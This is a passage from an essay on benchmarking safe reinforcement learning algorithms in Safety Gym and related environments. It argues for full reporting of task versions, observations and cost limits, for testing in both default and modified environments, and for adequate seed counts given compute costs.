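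Authors should copy a baseline's score from another paper only if the task version, observation, cost limit and training budget all match. If they don't, the gap between the two algorithms' scores also reflects differences between their environments.

### What one paper leaves open

The table applies these recommendations to LOOP. It covers the paper's section on safety experiments and the appendix on how Sikchi and colleagues set them up.

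| Item | Stated | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Task | PointGoal1 and CarGoal1 from Safety Gym | Version number and software release |
| Observation | 26 numbers, with the sensors named | How many numbers come from each sensor, and the reason for the change |
| Cost | The robot should avoid obstacles | Which events count, and how several in one step add up |
| Cost limit for baselines | safeLOOP's final cost, below 10 | The exact value for each task, and whether it is discounted |
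| Action repeat | 5 for all methods | How costs and rewards add up over the five steps |
| Episode length | Nothing | Whether it is still 1,000 steps |
| Seeds | Five | Nothing |
| Baselines | Existing code for all three | Whether anyone tuned them for the new observation and limit |
| Code | Sources of the baselines' code | Where to find the modified tasks |
| Default environment | Nothing | How any of the methods would score there |

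Whether a reported cost is discounted could matter a great deal. Sikchi and colleagues describe the baselines as optimising a discounted sum, but they compare safeLOOP's cost of less than 10 with Safety Gym's undiscounted limit of 25. If the 10 is also undiscounted, as seems likely, it is well below the usual limit. If it is discounted with γ at 0.99 and the cost is spread evenly over 1,000 steps, it corresponds to an undiscounted cost of about 100, four times the limit.

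Most of these gaps are probably harmless. The researchers may well have kept Safety Gym's cost rule and episode length and seen no need to restate them. One sentence saying that everything not listed follows Safexp-PointGoal1-v0, or its Car equivalent, would have filled several of the gaps.

### Four runs

If a paper fully describes its environment, readers can see that its scores are not comparable with those from a different environment, but they still can't tell which algorithm is better in the default one. Authors should therefore run their new method and at least one tuned baseline in both the default and the modified environment. The ranking can reverse between the two, as in the invented example of algorithms A and B, and readers need all four results to see whether it does.

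The design works best when the two environments differ in only one respect and use the same measure of return, and it needs enough seeds. The change in A's lead depends on four averages, while each lead depends on two. If the runs vary equally in all four cases, the margin of error for the change is about 1.4 times that of a single lead, and matching a single lead's precision takes twice as many seeds.

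Yu and colleagues come close to this design on PointGoal1 because they ran the safety editor on the default task and compared it with published baselines. In the customised tasks they rate each policy as follows:

score = min(1, target violation rate / actual violation rate) × success rate / SAC's success rate

SAC ignores cost here. A policy that exceeds the violation target by a factor of ten loses 90% of its score. Their results and the published ones together give all four values for the safety editor and PPO-Lagrangian.

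| Algorithm | Default PointGoal1 (return) | Customised PointGoal1 (score) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety editor | about 27 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | about 13 | 0.13 |

The safety editor beats PPO-Lagrangian in both environments, which is some evidence that its advantage does not depend on the sharper lidar. But the cost limit, the metric and when episodes end changed along with the sensor, so we can't tell from the table how much the sensor helped either algorithm. A Lagrangian version of SAC also scored 1.00 on the customised task. The paper doesn't report its result in the default environment, so we don't know whether the safety editor would beat it there.

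Results against the same baseline show why the training budget has to match. Averaged over the 12 customised Safety Gym tasks, the safety editor's score was about 51% higher than that of SAC with a Lagrangian in the main experiment, and 17% higher after 10 million steps. The comparison is rough because the percentages are relative to SAC's success rate, which also changed with longer training.

The baseline also needs fair tuning in both environments. At a minimum, each algorithm should get the same number of tuning runs. Following the Atari rule, researchers could choose settings on Button and report results on Goal, so that neither algorithm is tuned on the task used to test it.

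### Can researchers afford it?

Jordan and colleagues argue that rigorous benchmarking often requires too much computation. To estimate how many seeds a reliable ranking needs, they ran eight standard algorithms on 14 classic environments. They did about 334,000 runs for each combination, or roughly 37 million in total, which was enough to treat each combination's average as its true performance. They then simulated ordinary experiments by sampling between 10 and 1,000 of these runs per combination. They repeated this 1,000 times for each sample size and checked how often the 95% confidence intervals missed the true values.

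When every environment had equal weight, they found that the intervals were reliable only with at least 100 seeds per combination. They also tried weights chosen so that no algorithm could rank first merely because the weighting suited it. The intervals were then reliable with fewer seeds, but only because they were wider. At 100 seeds, the average width was 0.15 with equal weights and 0.18 with the other weights, on a scale where most scores lie between 0 and 1. Identifying the best algorithm could take 1,000 seeds or more, while influential papers have often used one, three or five.

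Yu and colleagues report that one run of their safety editor experiments on a Safety Gym task takes up to six hours on a machine with 32 processor cores and one graphics card. Testing their five main algorithms on 12 tasks with nine seeds each requires 540 runs, or up to 135 days on one such machine. With 100 seeds, the same experiment would take up to about four years.

Faster simulation weakens this objection. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that the full CRAX evaluation takes two weeks on a single H100 graphics processor and that an equivalent evaluation on Safety-Gymnasium would take close to a year. The estimate looks cautious, because it matches the low end of CRAX's speed advantage, which ranges from 25 to 180 times. At 180 times, the Safety-Gymnasium evaluation would take almost seven years.

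The evaluation mostly uses ten seeds, so 100 seeds would take about 20 weeks on one H100, or two weeks on ten. That is expensive but possible for a well-funded laboratory. A thousand seeds would take nearly four years on one H100.

CRAX helps less with model-based algorithms, the methods that most often come with a modified observation. These algorithms spend much of their time on their own predictions, and Tomilin and colleagues did not evaluate any of them. With its published settings, safeLOOP makes roughly 130,000 neural network predictions for every decision, so a faster simulator would speed it up much less. CRAX's Goal and Push tasks also differ from the originals, so they can't supply the missing results for Safety-Gymnasium's defaults.

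Jordan and colleagues suggest that researchers keep using benchmarks but make weaker claims about rankings and do more scientific testing, their term for controlled experiments that show how an algorithm works. Of the 144 NeurIPS 2022 papers with experiments that they surveyed, 91% included benchmarking and 35% included a scientific test.

In their own example, Jordan and colleagues compared ways of exploring a small simulated building with four rooms. A goal ten steps from the start earned 5 points, and one 17 steps from the start earned 10. Some agents received a bonus for trying unfamiliar actions, while others began episodes in places they had rarely visited. The researchers measured how good each agent's policy was from every position, as well as its return from the usual start. The agents that began in rarely visited places learned to act well in more of the building. A benchmark score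 would not have shown this, because it measures only the return from the usual start.

Huang and colleagues said they modified SafeDreamer's observation to make the model's learning easier, and a test of this kind could check whether it does. Researchers could record the same episodes with both pseudo-lidar and coordinates, train one prediction model on each version, and compare how well the two models predict whether the robot will be inside a hazard eight steps later. Both models have to predict the same event because an error of 0.1 in a lidar reading is not equivalent to an error of 0.1 metres in a coordinate. The test would need far fewer training runs than a benchmark. It would show whether coordinates improve the predictions, though not whether better predictions raise the agent's score.

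Renaming a task, listing the changes, releasing the code and stating the cost limit take almost no computing time. The objection about computing time applies only to the four-run design, and authors do not have to use that design on every task. Four results with ten seeds each, at six hours per run, would take ten days on a machine like the one Yu and colleagues used. Ten seeds can reveal a large reversal on one task, though they are too few to establish a general ranking by the standard of Jordan and colleagues. If a published baseline matches the default set-up exactly, authors can copy its score and skip a quarter of the runs.

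### When a method needs another observation

Some methods need information that the default sensors do not provide. For example, a planner that checks safety with a distance formula needs the coordinates of the hazards. Such a method cannot run in the default environment, but a baseline can run in both the default and modified environments. Comparing the baseline's two results shows how much the extra information helps an algorithm that does not depend on it. The paper should limit its claims to robots that have this information.

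Such a planner may also be able to run in the default environment, with an added program that estimates the coordinates from the lidar readings. The program would count as part of the algorithm, so its mistakes would affect the score, as they would on a real robot with imperfect perception.

Another option is to use the extra information only during training. Many algorithms train a policy with a second network, the critic, which estimates how good the policy's actions are. CRAX lets users give the two networks different observations, so the critic could learn from coordinates while the policy receives lidar. The trained policy runs without the coordinates, so its score is for the default task, but the paper should disclose that training used them. This would not be enough for LOOP, which also uses its learned model to plan each action after training.

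If a method can use the default observation, the paper should report its score with that observation, even if the score is low. Nothing in LOOP's design requires the 26-number observation, and Huang and colleagues do not claim that SafeDreamer could not use the default one. Jordan and colleagues similarly argue, about benchmarks in general, that researchers should show where an algorithm fails so that others know when to use it.

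### Tuning to the default

If every paper has to report results on the same default tasks, researchers may end up designing algorithms that work only there. Machado and colleagues saw this danger in Atari research, where some authors chose their settings on the same games they used for testing, or tuned them for each game separately. The games stand in for problems that are harder to specify, and Voelcker and colleagues point out that researchers do not need an agent that plays Atari well. Similarly, an algorithm that avoids hazards only with 16-bin pseudo-lidar would be of little use to someone building a robot.

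This is a good argument against reporting only default results, but the four-run design also includes a modified environment. Authors can use this second environment to test for overfitting by choosing all settings in the default environment and keeping them fixed. A method that then fails in the modified environment probably depends on details of the default, or at least on settings that suit it. Tuning separately in each environment instead measures how well each algorithm can do there, so authors have to report which approach they took.

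Benchmark developers can help by publishing more official variations. Machado and colleagues released a version of the Atari benchmark with additional game modes and difficulty levels, which gave researchers new shared tests. The maintainers of Safety-Gymnasium could do the same for common modifications by publishing a Goal task with coordinates and another with 64-bin lidar, each with its own name, version number and baseline scores. Researchers whose methods need coordinates would then have a standard task to use.
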